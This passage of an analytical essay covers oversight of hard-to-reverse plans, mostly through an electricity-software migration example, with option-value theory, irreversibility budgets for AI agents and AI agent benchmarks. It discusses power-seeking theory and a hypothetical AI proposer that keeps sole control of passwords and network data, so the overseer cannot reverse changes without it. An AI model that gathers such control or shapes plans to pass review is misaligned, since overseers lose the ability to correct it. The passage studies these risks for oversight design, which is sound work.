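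The electricity plan is a smaller example of an option with negative value. Staging was worth 114q − 56, where q is the probability of making the right decision at the gate. Suppose a new manager takes over before the gate and earns a bonus for cutting this year's spending, or hopes for a job with the supplier. If the manager makes the right decision only 40% of the time, staging is worth −10.4. The overseer would do better to refuse the plan at the start, and better still to commit to all of it, which was worth 32.

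Before relying on a later choice, an overseer should therefore ask who will make it and what that person stands to gain. Writing the conditions into a contract may help, as may requiring a second signature for any decision that departs from them. Both measures also restrict a later decision-maker who knows better, so they make most sense when the overseer has a specific reason to distrust that person.

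### Who is responsible after several reviews

Many people review a plan that has many approval gates. In a preliminary draft, *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, Ye (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how later review can weaken the first reviewer's reason to be careful. The first reviewer is an analyst who files a report that is either right or wrong. Careful work, which others cannot observe, makes the report more likely to be right. Later reviewers may keep or overturn it. Let Δ be the gain in the first report's accuracy from careful work, S the probability that a right report is still right after review, and R the probability that later reviewers repair a wrong one.

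An organisation can pay the analyst a bonus if the final decision turns out to be right. Careful work then raises the chance of the bonus by

Δ × (S − R)

Alternatively, the organisation can pay if the final decision agrees with the analyst's first report. Careful work then raises the chance of the bonus by

Δ × (S + R − 1)

Suppose careful work raises the accuracy of an analyst's first report from 70% to 90%, and later reviewers keep 95% of right reports and repair 80% of wrong ones. The final decision is then right 93.5% of the time if the analyst is careful and 90.5% otherwise, so careful work raises the chance of earning a bonus for a right decision by only 3 percentage points. It raises the chance that the first report agrees with the final decision by 15 points, from 72.5% to 87.5%. The organisation can therefore motivate the same effort with a bonus one-fifth the size if it rewards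 agreement instead.

Rewarding the outcome works better than rewarding agreement if later reviewers just copy the first report. S is then 1 and R is 0, so the first and last decisions always agree. Rewarding agreement therefore has no effect, while rewarding the outcome captures the full 20 points. Ye proves that agreement is the better basis when R is at least one half, provided that careful work raises the chance of each bonus.

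The model is not supported by data, and it assumes that the analyst always reports what the investigation found. A real reviewer whose bonus depends on agreement might instead recommend whatever later reviewers are likely to accept. Rewarding agreement is also risky if the later reviewers tend to miss the same problems as the first.

If the organisation keeps the first report and eventually learns the truth, it can compare the two directly. For the electricity plan, the organisation can record each reviewer's recommendation and reasons before they see anyone else's, then check the recommendations against the network's performance in year five, when some of the reviewers will have left. In the meantime, the overseer can track how often later reviewers overturn a recommendation. If they never overturn one, even when a colleague has planted a flaw for them to find, the extra reviews are causing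 delay without improving scrutiny.

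## Plans that pass the test and still remove the overseer's choices

Careful reviewers can still approve a plan that the overseer cannot reverse. They may look at one step at a time, count options that belong to someone other than the overseer, rely on the proposer's figures, or assume the operator will do everything it promised.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose the electricity operator switches 30 districts to the new software, one at a time. Only one team of engineers still knows the old software well enough to switch a district back, which takes a week. Each request for approval can truthfully state that the operator could undo the step within a week. But if the new software turns out to be faulty, the operator has to switch back all 30 districts, which would take the team 30 weeks.

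Steps can also depend on each other. Once neighbouring districts exchange data through the new software, switching one of them back may cut it off from the rest. Even if the steps are unrelated, small chances of failure accumulate. If engineers can undo any one step with a probability of 98%, and their failures are independent, the chance that they can undo all of 50 steps is

0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36

*Revisable by Design* (2026), which studies agents whose instructions change partway through a task, gives a simple lower limit for this accumulation:

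expected number of actions that are costly or impossible to undo ≥ (1 − ρ) × n

Here n is the number of actions so far, and ρ (rho) is the task's reversibility ratio, roughly the share of its actions that the agent can undo exactly or that change nothing. With a ratio of 0.95, an agent that has taken 200 actions should expect at least ten that it can't undo exactly. So an overseer who hears that 95% of a plan's steps are reversible should ask how many steps there are.

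The overseer should be wary if each request for approval states how much work and time it would take to undo the next step, but none states the total for undoing every step so far. The overseer should ask for that total at each approval. If switching back ten districts would take more than ten times as much work as switching back one, the steps depend on each other. If it would take ten times as long, the districts probably all need the same engineers.

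### A budget for irreversible actions

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a running total for military AI agents, because tool calls that are individually minor and authorised can together become impossible to reverse. Each tool call *a* gets an irreversibility score ι(*a*) (iota) between 0 and 1. A read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The score takes into account how far someone can reverse the change, how many people or things it affects, and how urgently someone would have to reverse it. The agent adds up the scores as it works:

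irreversibility used = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause and ask a person to authorise it again. It must also show the commander its planned tool calls and how much of the budget they would use. Developers build the scoring system, and the agencies that buy the agent check that the scores are accurate and that nothing can bypass the limit. A group of agents also has a collective budget. In Sahoo's hypothetical scenario, eight surveillance drones have individual budgets of 5.0, which add up to 40, but a collective budget of 25.0. The collective limit would stop the group before all eight had used up their own budgets.

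The budget addresses accumulation, but an agent with a budget of 5.0 could still take five fully irreversible actions before the total made it pause. The budget therefore can't replace a rule that requires explicit authorisation for each irreversible action.

Adding the scores of separate actions may also misstate their combined effect. Suppose a company has a file and one backup. Deleting either copy might score 0.1 because the other remains, so deleting both would total only 0.2, even though the contents would be lost for good. In the electricity plan, the operator could end the old supplier's support contract while its own engineers still know the software, or lose those engineers while the supplier can still help. Either loss would be much easier to recover from than both. A sum can also be too high, since sending the same document twice to the same company reveals little more than sending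 it once.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a related problem. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company would tolerate a total of $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A price alert then gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. Checks on individual purchases approved every order, yet the total exceeded the limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With ten agents the total stayed within the limit, but with 1,000 it reached 48 times the limit.

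Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then added a shared budget. They charged 52% of each purchase's value to it, although the company would lose only 25% on average after recovering what it could. When the charges were accurate, the total never went over the limit. They also introduced errors in separate tests.

| Error in the charges | Share of runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Charges at half the correct level | 32% |
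| Recovery falls from 75% to 25% during the rush to buy | 59% |
| Agents record final payments as refundable | 77% |

The third row shows why a cautious charge for each action may not be enough. When the company can recover only 25% of each purchase, its average loss of 75% is well above the 52% that the budget charged. The same event made the agents spend more and made their spending harder to recover. A storm could have the same effect on the electricity operator by exposing faults in many districts while the engineers who could switch those districts back are busy restoring supply.

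Mohammadi and Bindschaedler think a simple sum, like Sahoo's, suits settings with few actions and close human supervision, but not large groups of agents. Their results come from a simulation in which they chose how losses behave, so the percentages don't predict how often a real budget would fail.

Someone also has to choose the limit. In the purchasing simulation, raising the budget to twice the tolerable loss let the total exceed that loss in up to a third of runs. The researchers could measure this because they had defined the tolerable loss in dollars. A commander who chooses 5.0 has no such measure, and Sahoo acknowledges that the framework's metrics still need calibration. Calibration could start with scoring past operations that proved hard to reverse and checking whether the budget would have forced a pause in time.

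For the electricity plan, the overseer could set the limit in weeks or money instead of points. If the operator must always be able to restore the old software everywhere within eight weeks, one team can support eight converted districts. The operator would have to train a second team or ask for a new decision before converting a ninth. Engineers would directly estimate the time or money needed to restore the old software everywhere, so the overseer wouldn't need scores that add up.

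### Options that belong to the proposer

A plan may leave many options open to the proposer and few to the overseer. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, explain mathematically why options are useful to almost anyone who holds them. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For an agent in state s,

power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average, over possible goals, of (V(s) − R(s))

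V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it pursued the goal perfectly. R(s) is the reward for its present state, which it can no longer influence. γ is the discount factor, and the first term turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can either be shut down permanently or stay on and move freely among three rooms. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 once it is shut down and 3/4 in any of the rooms, where it can choose the best of the three.

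The theorem is about what an agent would do, so it requires a further argument. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six. An agent that maximises its average reward over the long run would stay on in the other 18, or three-quarters of the cases. Whatever the rewards are, the agent does better under most assignments by keeping the larger set of options.

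The general result has four main conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent knows which one it is in.
- The agent acts optimally for its goal.
- The options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow the other, once someone relabels the states. The agent also can't reach either set of options by another route.
- "Most" means most of the ways to reassign the same rewards among the states, and every reassignment counts equally.

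Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects mainly to the last condition. He values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces someone who would rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to reassign the numbers so that he prefers a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, a trained agent gets its goals from its training, not from a random shuffle. Turner and colleagues note that some reassignments may be more likely than others.

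Thorstad also shows how much the count depends on how someone describes the world. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward assignments favour entering it and never leaving. An agent that recognised those states as equivalent would value them all alike, but then counting states wouldn't predict its behaviour. Relative reachability depends on the description in the same way.

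Thorstad adds that an agent could keep its options open without disempowering people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

On his website, turntrout, lead author Turner now calls the argument's focus on optimal behaviour "misleading as an alignment frame". *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the theory to agents that choose in other ways, including some that learn from experience. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of the idea and argues that it predicts behaviour better when agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

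An overseer doesn't need to settle this dispute. Thorstad's criticism concerns what an agent will probably do, but the overseer's problem arises even if the proposer doesn't want power. Options help their holder pursue both good and bad goals, so having many of them is no evidence that a plan is good. Having many options also doesn't show that the overseer can use any of them.

Suppose the AI system that proposed the electricity plan also runs the migration. It keeps both versions of the software ready and could restore the old one within an hour. Every earlier state is still reachable, so the plan gets an excellent score. But only the AI system has the current network data and the passwords, and the engineers have never switched a district back without its help. If the overseer wants to return to the old software because the AI system has become unreliable, that option may be useless.

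Waghmare and Sufi's class for restorable actions doesn't protect the overseer's choices, because it requires only that the agent can restore the earlier state. The overseer needs a measure of what they can still do, including when the proposer is unavailable or refuses to help. Turner and colleagues cite some encouraging research on games, in which agents that increased a person's influence over events behaved helpfully and agents that reduced it behaved like adversaries.

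If a proposal says only that the operator "can" reverse a change, the overseer should ask who would do it and with whose passwords. The overseer's engineers should then try reversing the change with the proposer's system disconnected. If they fail, the overseer depends on the proposer to reverse it.

### Estimates from someone who wants approval

The proposer of a plan usually knows the most about what it would take to undo it, but also benefits if the overseer thinks undoing it would be easy. The proposer's estimate may therefore understate the difficulty even if nobody lies. For instance, a supplier may assume that its best engineers will be available, or leave out costs that customers would bear.

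Choosing between proposals makes this worse. Suppose three plans would each cost 20 million to reverse, and each proposer's honest estimate is equally likely to be 15 or 25 million. An overseer who picks the plan with the lowest estimate will see a figure of 15 million unless all three are 25, which happens one time in eight. The average winning estimate is therefore

(7 ÷ 8) × 15 + (1 ÷ 8) × 25 = 16.25 million

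which is 3.75 million too low, although no individual estimate was biased.

Charges that are too high are also easier for the overseer to notice than charges that are too low. In the purchasing simulation, charges that were too low let the total exceed the limit with no sign of a problem in the records. Charges at four times the correct level blocked nearly all the purchases, which a manager would notice and could correct. This supports setting charges high when the correct level is uncertain, as long as someone reviews them when they block useful work.

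Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend that charges never come from the agent. In their design, a separate pricing service sets them and gives an action of unknown type the highest charge among the types it might belong to. Auditors compare the charges with what the company actually recovered. The overseer of the electricity plan could similarly ask engineers from another operator for an estimate before they see the proposer's figure. The engineers' pay shouldn't depend on whether the plan goes ahead. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning sign, as is a recovery cost that stays the same from year to year without explanation.

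Independent experts can share the proposer's optimism, so the overseer should also use recovery drills, which rehearse the return, to correct the estimate. On the estimating sheet, reinstalling the old software and retraining staff after three years would cost 6 million. If a drill in one district cost three times what the proposer predicted, and the same error applied everywhere, that item would rise to 18 million and the total would rise from 20.2 million to 32.2 million.

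One drill is weak evidence for such a large correction, but it is a good reason to ask for a new estimate. The overseer should choose the district and the date, since a proposer might pick the easiest place and prepare for weeks. Some drills should cover several districts at once to show whether the recoveries compete for the same people. The overseer can also ask the supplier to commit by contract to carrying out the return at the quoted price, since a refusal may mean that the supplier doesn't trust its own figure.

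### Promises that drop out after approval

The operator may carry out a different plan from the one the overseer approved. This matters most when the plan is reversible only because the operator has promised extra work, such as keeping the old software up to date. That work brings no visible benefit while the new software runs well, so it is easy to postpone.

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson et al., 2026) studied whether AI agents did what they said they would do in Civilization VI, a strategy game in which a match can last more than 300 turns. The agents kept a diary that included specific plans for the next five to ten turns, such as founding a second city. Andrews and colleagues found 142 commitments in 27 diary entries they selected from 13 matches. After 20 turns, twice the longest period the plans were meant to cover, the agents had carried out 54.2% of the commitments fully, 18.3% partly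 and 27.5% not at all.

These figures describe the selected commitments and may not apply to agents in general. Andrews and colleagues chose entries from early, middle and late in the matches rather than at random, and left out seven because the labelling software produced unreadable results. Another AI model judged whether the agents had kept each commitment, though it agreed with one of the researchers on 92 of the 100 they checked. The agents were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and newer models may do better. The measure also can't distinguish forgetting a plan from sensibly changing it. An agent that cancels a new city because an enemy army has arrived is probably right to do so.

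The agents also checked every player's progress towards victory only about every 30 to 75 turns, though their guide recommended doing so every 20. In eight of 20 defeats, the agent didn't check at all during the last 20 turns, when a rival's approaching victory was already visible. More frequent checks might not have saved those matches. But an overseer who relies on a proposer's promise to watch for early signs of failure should make sure that someone is doing it.

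A plan may be reversible only if several promises are kept. Suppose the electricity operator can return to the old software only if it has kept the licence, the network data, the spare equipment, the trained engineers and the support contract. If it has a 90% chance of keeping each one, independently of the others, the chance that it keeps all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

EffectMatch, the program that compares an agent's lasting changes with the approved outcome, could miss a problem like this if the approved outcome doesn't include the upkeep. The overseer should therefore list every promise the return depends on, with a date and the evidence that would show the operator had kept it. An engineer's training certificate may be out of date, so a recent drill is better evidence. A progress report that covers the new installations in detail but omits the upkeep is a warning sign.

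The proposer may have a good reason to change the plan, so the overseer shouldn't insist on every original detail. But if a change affects the operator's ability to go back, the proposer should explain it beforehand and ask for approval again. The overseer can enforce this by releasing the money for the next group of districts only after the engineers have shown that they can still switch the previous group back.

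## How insisting on reversibility can reject good long-term plans

An overseer who guards against all of these failures may refuse almost everything that is hard to reverse. That mistake is easy to miss because a bad plan that goes ahead causes visible outages and losses, while nobody sees what a rejected good plan would have achieved.

### Benefits lost while waiting

In the worked example, committing to the electricity plan at once was worth 32, and staging it with an 80% accurate signal was worth 35.2. Both figures assumed that a good plan yields 220. If the year spent on the first stage reduces that to 200, staging is worth

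−20 + 0.6 × 0.8 × (200 − 90) − 0.4 × 0.2 × 90 = 25.6

and the overseer should commit at once.

Even a short delay can make staging the worse choice. Staging loses its advantage once the yield falls below about 213, a loss of 3%. If the operator loses 5% of the benefits for each year of delay, that takes about seven months. With a perfect signal, staging would stay ahead until the yield fell below about 177, a loss of 20%, so a longer delay can be justified when the overseer can learn more from the gate.

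The overseer rarely bears the losses from delay. If the new software would have prevented some blackouts, customers go through those blackouts during the extra year without it, and they probably don't know that anyone chose to wait.

A defender of option value can reply that the theory already accounts for these losses. In the widget example, Pindyck adds the value of the lost option, 386, to the factory's cost of 800, and compares the total of 1,186 with the factory's value of 1,100. A valuable enough plan can justify losing the option, as the factory could in the earlier variation where widgets sold for 200 in the first year. I think this reply is right. The theory doesn't support an overseer who treats reversibility as a requirement that no benefit can outweigh.

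### Opportunities that expire

Refusing a plan can be irreversible, because the proposer may not be able to offer it again when the overseer is ready to approve it. Waiting a year was worth 386 to the widget firm, compared with 300 for building now, assuming the opportunity would still exist. If the chance of losing the opportunity during the year is more than about 22%, the firm should build now.

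Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD chapter on quasi-option value discusses the argument that governments should postpone action on global warming until the science improves. Money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, which favours waiting. But warming continues in the meantime, and that damage may be irreversible too. The overseer therefore has to compare two potentially irreversible losses, and labelling one choice "cautious" doesn't help with the comparison.

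The electricity plan has a smaller version of the same problem. The old supplier's support contract ends in year four. If the overseer refuses the plan and the operator can't extend the contract, the operator will have to run unsupported software or replace it in a hurry. The overseer should fill in the estimating sheet twice, once for approval and once for refusal. The second sheet would show what the operator would lose from a refusal, how late the refusal could still be reversed, and how much more the replacement would cost by then.

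Proposers may invent deadlines. Anyone can check when a patent expires, but a supplier can usually renew a discount after its stated end date. The overseer should ask who set the deadline and what it would cost to extend it. If the supplier will hold its price for a year in return for a fee, the operator can pay the fee and run a pilot before committing. In the worked example, it should pay no more than 3.2, the difference between staging the plan and committing to it now.

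### Projects that take years to build

The simplest models assume that a firm can wait for good news and then start earning immediately. In *Investment Lags* (1996), Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange instead model a firm that earns nothing until some years after it decides to invest, and that can abandon the project if prices turn out badly.

A firm that waits for prices to rise before it starts building will miss part of the boom. If it starts earlier, it will be ready, and if prices fall instead, it can abandon the project and limit its loss. Greater uncertainty makes very high and very low prices more likely. Since abandoning the project limits the loss when prices are very low, uncertainty increases the expected gain from starting early. Bar-Ilan and Strange found that more uncertainty can therefore lead a firm to invest sooner, which is the opposite of the usual result.

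An invented example shows how this can happen. Starting a plan costs 20, and finishing it a year later costs another 80. The finished plan is worth 95 on average, so committing to the whole plan at the outset would lose 5 on average. If the operator starts now, it will learn the plan's true value before paying the 80. It could instead wait a year, learn the value, and then decide whether to spend the full 100. The table shows the expected gain from each choice, ignoring discounting.

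| Possible values, equally likely | Start now | Wait, if delay costs 30% of the value | Wait, if delay costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 or 105 | −5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 45 or 145 | 12.5 | 0.75 | 22.5 |

In the first row, the uncertainty is small and the operator shouldn't start now. In the second row, where the uncertainty is large, an operator that starts now will finish the plan if it turns out to be worth 145 and abandon it if it turns out to be worth 45, for an expected value of −20 + 0.5 × (145 − 80) = 12.5. Starting now is then much better than waiting if delay reduces the plan's value by 30%. If delay doesn't reduce the value, waiting is better in both rows, as in the widget example.

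*Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) later showed that the result depends on the length of the lag, using a version of the model with an exact solution. Uncertainty always discouraged investment when the lag was short. With a long enough lag, increasing uncertainty first raised the profit level at which the firm should invest, then lowered it. Longer lags widened the range in which uncertainty encouraged investment.

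*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* derives an extreme case in which the lag exceeds a certain threshold and the discount rate is zero. The firm should then invest at the same time and on the same scale as it would without uncertainty. Darby, Hughes Hallett and colleagues, in *The Impact of Exchange Rate Uncertainty on the Level of Investment*, used a Dixit-Pindyck model and also found that uncertainty can reduce or increase investment, depending partly on how the risk of being stuck with an unwanted investment compares with the cost of waiting.

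These results are theoretical, and some evidence points against them. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) tested several theories on a panel of US manufacturing firms and found that uncertainty reduced investment, as the standard theory of irreversible investment predicts. But the panel mixes many types of investment, so it provides little evidence about the projects with the longest lags. For ordinary investments, an overseer should probably still expect uncertainty to favour waiting.

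Bar-Ilan and Strange's argument for starting early also depends on being able to abandon the project. In the table, an operator that had to finish whatever it started would lose 5 in both rows. The argument therefore supports approving a plan only if the operator can abandon it at a limited loss, but it doesn't require that anyone be able to restore the original state. An overseer who insists on full restoration would reject a plan that meets only the first condition.

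### What only investing can reveal

The widget firm learns next year's price whether or not it builds. Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman studied the opposite case in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981). In what they call a sequential development project, the developer pays in stages and gets nothing until the end, but each stage reveals more about what the finished project will be worth, and the developer can stop after any stage. They showed that funding the early stages can be right even if the project as a whole would lose money on average.

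Suppose a new type of battery needs three stages of work that cost 10, 20 and 70. It will be worth 300 if the results of the first two stages are both favourable, and nothing otherwise. Each result has a 50% chance of being favourable. Committing to all three stages is worth

0.25 × 300 − 100 = −25

If the developer can stop after an unfavourable result, the project is worth

−10 + 0.5 × (−20 + 0.5 × (300 − 70)) = 37.5

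The early spending is irreversible. Half the time the developer loses 10, and a quarter of the time it loses 30, with nothing to sell afterwards. An overseer who required every stage to be reversible would refuse the project, and so would one who kept waiting for better information, because the information doesn't exist until someone pays for it. An overseer who instead limited how much the developer could lose before the next gate would allow the project.

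Roberts and Weitzman's argument depends on the early stages being cheap relative to what they reveal. If the battery's first stage cost 50 instead of 10, the project would be worth −2.5 and the overseer should refuse it. A proposer can also describe almost any spending as learning. The overseer can check by asking which result would end the project. If no result would, the stage provides no useful information.

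### Proposers who fear the next gate

So far, we have assumed that the proposer's plan is the same whether or not the overseer might stop it. In practice, proposers who expect an early review may choose plans that will look good at it.

Suppose a team has two years of work ahead, and each successful year is worth 100. Its old method succeeds half the time. A new method has a 40% chance of working every time and a 60% chance of never working. If the team uses the old method in both years, it can expect to produce 100. If it tries the new method in the first year, and returns to the old one if that fails, it can expect

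0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 110

Trying the new method is better, although it makes a bad first year more likely. But if the overseer cancels the team's funding after a bad first year, the team has a 50% chance of keeping it with the old method and only a 40% chance with the new one. A team that mainly wants to keep its funding will choose the old method. Even a team that tries the new one now produces only 80 on average, because it can't go back to the old method after a bad first year.

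Gustavo Manso analyses this kind of problem in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). He concludes that the best way to motivate people to explore is to tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and to pay well for success later. Rewarding early success can discourage exploration because familiar methods are more likely to succeed early. He also finds that people need to know in advance that they will have time to recover from a failure.

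*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), by Florian Ederer and Manso, provides some experimental support for this. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand. They explored more, and found the best location more often, if their pay depended only on profits in the second half of the game than if they received a share of profits throughout. The threat of early termination discouraged exploration, and a severance payment reduced this effect. A lemonade stand is very different from an electricity network, but the experiment isolates the effect of the incentives, which is difficult to do in real organisations.

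The threat of a stop can also discourage people who have to invest alongside the proposer. Pindyck suggests that stable and credible government policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives do. Similarly, if engineers and suppliers suspect that the overseer will cancel the electricity plan at the first excuse, they may spend little time learning the new software, which makes a bad result at the gate more likely.

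An AI that proposes plans has no career to protect, but it could still learn the same habit. If its developers train it by rewarding it when overseers renew its plans after a year, training will favour plans that look good after a year.

Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf give a counterargument in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (2013). They agree that tolerating failure encourages people to try new things, but argue that an investor who has promised to tolerate it can't afford to fund the most experimental projects. Those projects are worth funding only if the investor can stop funding them quickly, an ability they call the guillotine.

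In the earlier venture capital example, the test was worth up to $89 to an investor who would stop after a negative result. An investor who has promised to continue after a negative result expects to lose $10 on the project, even if the test is free, and so won't fund it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that if all investors compete for entrepreneurs by promising to tolerate negative results, the most radical projects may get no money.

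The two arguments are easier to reconcile if the overseer judges the plan separately from the people who proposed it. The overseer can stop a plan as soon as the agreed evidence is bad and still give its team another project or a generous severance payment, so the team has less reason to avoid risky ideas.

### Scientists on long and short funding cycles

*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso, compared two ways of funding biologists in the United States to look for the effects of tolerating failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, supported scientists for five years at a time and let them change direction. It was fairly lenient at the first review, and if it decided not to renew, it phased out its support. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically lasted three to five years and paid for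 a specified project, and the NIH was less lenient about renewal.

The study compared how output changed over time for 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards in similar fields. Within the second group, it gave more weight to scientists whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists.

Azoulay and colleagues estimate that HHMI support increased the number of papers by 39%, and the number of papers in the top 1% by citations by 96%. HHMI scientists also produced about 35% more flops, defined as papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for age. The researchers interpret the increases in both hits and flops as a sign of greater risk-taking. However, flops increased by about as much as papers overall, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, and the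 increase in hits is the stronger evidence of risk-taking.

The main problem is selection, because HHMI tries to choose scientists who are about to do exceptional work, and its reviewers may notice promise that doesn't show in a publication record. Weighting the comparison group can correct only for what the researchers could measure. HHMI scientists also received generous funding, more freedom, prestige and better feedback, so the study is better evidence for the whole package than for any one part, such as the longer funding cycle.

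Xuan Tian and Tracy Yue Wang found a similar pattern among venture capitalists in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (2014). They measured an investor's tolerance by how long it had kept funding companies that eventually failed. Companies that went public with the backing of more tolerant investors later produced more patents, and other patents cited theirs more often. Guler's study, in contrast, treated reluctance to end an investment as a weakness. The same reluctance can help a company with a slow but good idea and waste money on one with a bad idea.

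In both studies, failure also did little harm to outsiders. A failed biology experiment costs a funder some money, while a failed control system could black out a city. The findings give an electricity overseer reason to tolerate a disappointing number of staff errors in a one-district pilot, but not software that fails to track the network.

### Cancer trials and the attraction of early results

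People may also avoid long-term projects before any overseer sees them. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied this among cancer drug developers.

A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer. Patients with advanced cancers tend to die sooner, so a trial can show an effect sooner. A trial of a drug to treat early-stage cancer or prevent cancer may take many more years. Companies normally apply for patents before their trials begin, and a patent lasts for 20 years from the application. A company that then needs five years to reach the market has 15 years of protected sales, while one that needs 12 years has eight. Companies may also favor shorter trials simply because they care too much about the near future.

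Budish and colleagues combined US cancer survival data with a register of clinical trials from 1973 to 2011, grouping both by type of cancer and how far it had spread. They found that a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 8.7% fewer trials.

That correlation alone doesn't show that companies avoid long trials. Patients with deadlier cancers may want new treatments more, or those cancers may offer better scientific opportunities. But Budish and colleagues found that the correlation was stronger for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones, which fits an explanation based on commercial incentives. It also disappeared for blood cancers such as leukaemia, where companies didn't have to wait for survival results because regulators had long accepted early endpoints such as blood cell counts.

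The researchers estimate that US patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the bias. The figure is rough because it assumes that research on other cancers would have responded to early endpoints as blood cancer research did. Blood cancers may differ from other cancers for reasons unrelated to trial length, so the size of the bias is less certain than its direction.

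This did not require any regulator to reject a long trial. An overseer who sets early gates may therefore never see the long-term plans that those gates discourage, and could sincerely believe that nobody has good ones.

Early endpoints could correct some of this bias, but they have to predict the result people care about, which they didn't always do for drugs with accelerated approval. Budish and colleagues also consider changing when patent protection starts, so that a long trial doesn't use it up. An overseer can make a similar change with almost no effort. If approvals expire unless renewed, the overseer should set each expiry date according to when useful evidence is due, instead of giving every plan the same three years.

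### Paying too much to keep options open

People may dislike losing an option even when it has little value. Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely tested this in *Keeping Doors Open* (2004). Participants had a limited number of clicks in a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Each click inside a room paid a small random amount, and moving to another room used up a click. The rooms paid about the same on average, so a player who had tried each one gained little by continuing to switch.

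In one version of the game, all the doors stayed available. In the other, a door shrank each time the player clicked elsewhere, and disappeared after 15 clicks unless the player went back to it. Players moved between rooms much more often when doors could disappear. They still did so when they knew more about the payments, when they had more practice, and when the cost of keeping a door open was more obvious. In his book *Predictably Irrational* (2008), Ariely says players with disappearing doors earned about 15% less.

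The final experiment suggested that players disliked losing a door, rather than valuing the flexibility it gave them. This difference matters to an overseer because flexibility is worth a sacrifice if someone might use it, but the discomfort of losing an option is a poor guide to its value.

The game leaves out the changing conditions that real plans face. A player who thought the payments might improve in another room would be right to check it from time to time. The evidence also calls for caution, because in 2021 the journal *PNAS* retracted a different paper that Ariely had co-written after it was found to contain fabricated data. Ariely denies fabricating the data, and the retraction doesn't concern the door game, but an independent replication with more participants would make the result easier to rely on.

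Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people overvalue keeping their options open. The OECD chapter describes a survey by Strazzera and colleagues (2010) about a wetland in Sardinia. Residents who heard that there was more to learn about the wetland's scientific and cultural value placed a significant premium on options that avoided irreversible changes. The premium could reflect a sensible response to the chance of learning more, or the same dislike of losing an option, and the survey can't separate the two.

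In the electricity plan, maintaining the old software is worthwhile only if the chance of having to go back to it is high enough. An overseer who renews the upkeep every year without estimating that chance behaves like the players in the door game. By year eight, the new software may have worked through several storms, and the operator should probably stop maintaining the old software.

### A simulated business that loses money first

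*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested AI agents on a task in which early caution can cost a company money. Each agent ran a fictional software company, NovaMind, which started with $1 million and no customers, for 500 simulated days. The score was the company's cash at the end, and the simulation stopped if the company went bankrupt.

The agent could set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers. It had to spend money immediately, but the revenue came later. Research projects took days or weeks, customers paid at intervals, and unhappy customers might not leave until their next bill. The agent had to infer how satisfied customers were from sales records, complaints and posts on a simulated social network. Competitors improved their products from time to time, which made customers more demanding.

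In the best run by Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, the company's cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30, then grew to $12.6 million by day 500. An overseer who required the company to still have its initial cash at day 30 would have stopped this run, and the company would have lost about $374,000 instead of gaining $11.6 million. Chen and colleagues plot the cash at day 50 but don't give a figure, so the day 30 comparison is the most precise one available.

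An overseer who saw a company lose more than a third of its cash in a month would still have had good reason to worry. The researchers chose this run because it ended well, and most of the models they tested couldn't complete the simulation without going bankrupt. But the overseer couldn't have told from cash alone whether the agent was building a business or wasting money.

Protecting cash was not a good strategy either. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, responded to setbacks by repeatedly cutting its spending. In the first version of the results, it avoided bankruptcy in all three runs, but even its best run finished with only about $390,000. A simple program that followed fixed rules, without a language model, finished with $15.76 million. The researchers had tried 24 sets of rules, and the best one used the highest of the three spending levels. The program had some advantages, since it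 could use the simulator's own table of which advertising channels worked best, while the agents had to find this out.

A better early signal may be whether the agent understands what is happening to its company. Every week, each agent had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, the stronger models made smaller errors on average than the others. This result comes from only a few models, and forecasting skill may be a result of general ability. An overseer could still ask the proposer to predict the early losses before the plan starts. A loss that matches the prediction is much less worrying than an unexpected loss of the same size.

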